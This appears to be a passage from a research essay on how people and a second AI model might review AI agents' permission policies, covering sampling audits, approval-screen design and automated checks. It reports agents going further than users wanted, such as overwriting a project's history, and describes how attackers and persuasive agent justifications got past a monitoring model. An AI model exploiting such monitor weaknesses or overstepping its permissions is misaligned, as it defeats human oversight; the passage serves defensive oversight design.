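Choosing which policies to read helps a lot. Suppose a tenth of the policies let an agent send money or data outside the company, and that these include 80 of the 100 bad ones. A random check within this group has an 8% chance of finding a bad policy, so 36 checks give about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The company should still sample the rest, because its guess about where the bad policies are could be wrong.

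Any audit also needs records, and only 20% of the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed reported logging or auditing what their agents did.

### Ways of showing a policy

Whoever designs the approval screen has to decide what the reviewer sees and in what order. No published study seems to have compared the options below on agent policies, so the evidence for each is indirect.

Showing the reason first makes a policy easy to read but is probably the riskiest choice. Fok and Weld cite several studies in which people who saw an AI's explanation before forming their own view were drawn towards its answer.

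Showing the rule first avoids this, but many users can't read the rule. Before showing them anything, a designer could instead ask them what the agent should be allowed to do. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study of such *forcing functions*, which include making people wait before they see an explanation. The forcing functions made people accept less wrong advice, but also less correct advice, and people did best with the versions they liked least. Users would soon switch off a step like this if it appeared forty times a day, so it is better suited to large payments.

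Showing test cases beside the reason has the best support, because test cases resemble the highlighted routes in the mazes. For the room-booking rule, the screen could list a one-hour booking and a ten-hour booking, both marked "allowed". A reviewer who knows that the meeting lasts an hour can see the mistake without reading any code. The enforcer should produce the verdicts, and the generator shouldn't choose the cases, because it could easily pick ones that make its rule look good. Reviewers may not write many cases themselves, since they averaged only 2.4 simple tests per program in Wen and colleagues' pilot study.

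Progent asks for approval only of changes that widen an agent's permissions, which gives people less to read. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected *diffs*, which show exactly what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four types of action without a close look, including reading secret files and running destructive commands. This is only a correlation, and careful people may both inspect diffs and look closely before approving actions. Small expansions can add up to a large one, so the approval screen should compare the new policy with the last one that a person read, not just with the previous version.

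A designer could also show the case against a rule. Bansal and colleagues tried highlighting the evidence for two possible answers instead of one. In a pilot study, this seemed to make people less likely to follow wrong advice, but in the main study it didn't make them significantly more accurate overall. For a rule that permits email, the equivalent would be a sentence on what a hijacked agent could do with email access. This would be easy to add, but the evidence for it is still too weak to rely on.

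These choices matter only if the reviewer can stop a bad rule, which the acting chair in the humanities grants case could not do.

### A second model as reviewer

A second model could read all 10,000 policies without tiring. The best evidence on how well this might work comes from Anthropic's automated check, though it reviews individual actions instead of policies. In the experiment with planted commands, the testers stopped 15% of the commands that the check would also have stopped, but only six, or 5%, of those it would have allowed. Six is a small number, but it suggests that an inattentive person adds very little to a model's review.

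The commands in that experiment were plainly dangerous. Anthropic's earlier account also covers 52 real cases in which an agent went further than its user wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. When it missed one, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as something the user had agreed to. For example, it could treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. A model reviewing policies would have the same difficulty, because it also has to judge how much a short request permits.

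Attackers can also look for a reviewing model's weak points. The AI safety company Apollo Research wrote attacks to get past Anthropic's check. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after improvements. A reviewing model may misread a request in the same way the generator did, particularly if both are versions of the same model.

Stated reasons can mislead models as well as people. Anthropic removes an AI agent's own messages before checking its actions, because the agent could otherwise justify a bad action persuasively enough to get it approved. The check did worse on the cases where the agent overstepped when those messages and the tools' results were left in, but that test doesn't separate the effect of the agent's justifications from that of the extra text. Removing the user's messages as well made the check miss even fewer dangerous actions, but the check then blocked things that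 users had plainly asked for.

A model reviewing a policy should therefore first judge the rule against the request, without seeing the generator's reason. It can then compare the reason with the rule. If it approves a rule only after reading the reason, a person should check that rule, because the reason may have supplied a fact the model lacked or may just have been persuasive.

A second model could greatly reduce the number of policies people have to read. As a rough estimate, suppose it catches 89% of bad policies, as Anthropic's check did with planted commands, and wrongly flags 0.4% of good ones, the check's rate on ordinary work inside the company. On a day with 10,000 policies, 100 of them bad, it would flag 89 bad ones and about 40 good ones. People could read those in a little over four hours, while reading all 10,000 would take 333 hours.

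The other 11 bad policies, whose faults the model was worst at recognising, would be among nearly 9,900 that it had passed. Finding even one of them by random sampling would take about 2,700 checks, or 90 hours. A company could find more of them by planting policies with known faults, running test cases through the enforcer and investigating every accident. It should also send some of the policies that the model passed to human reviewers without telling them the model's verdict.
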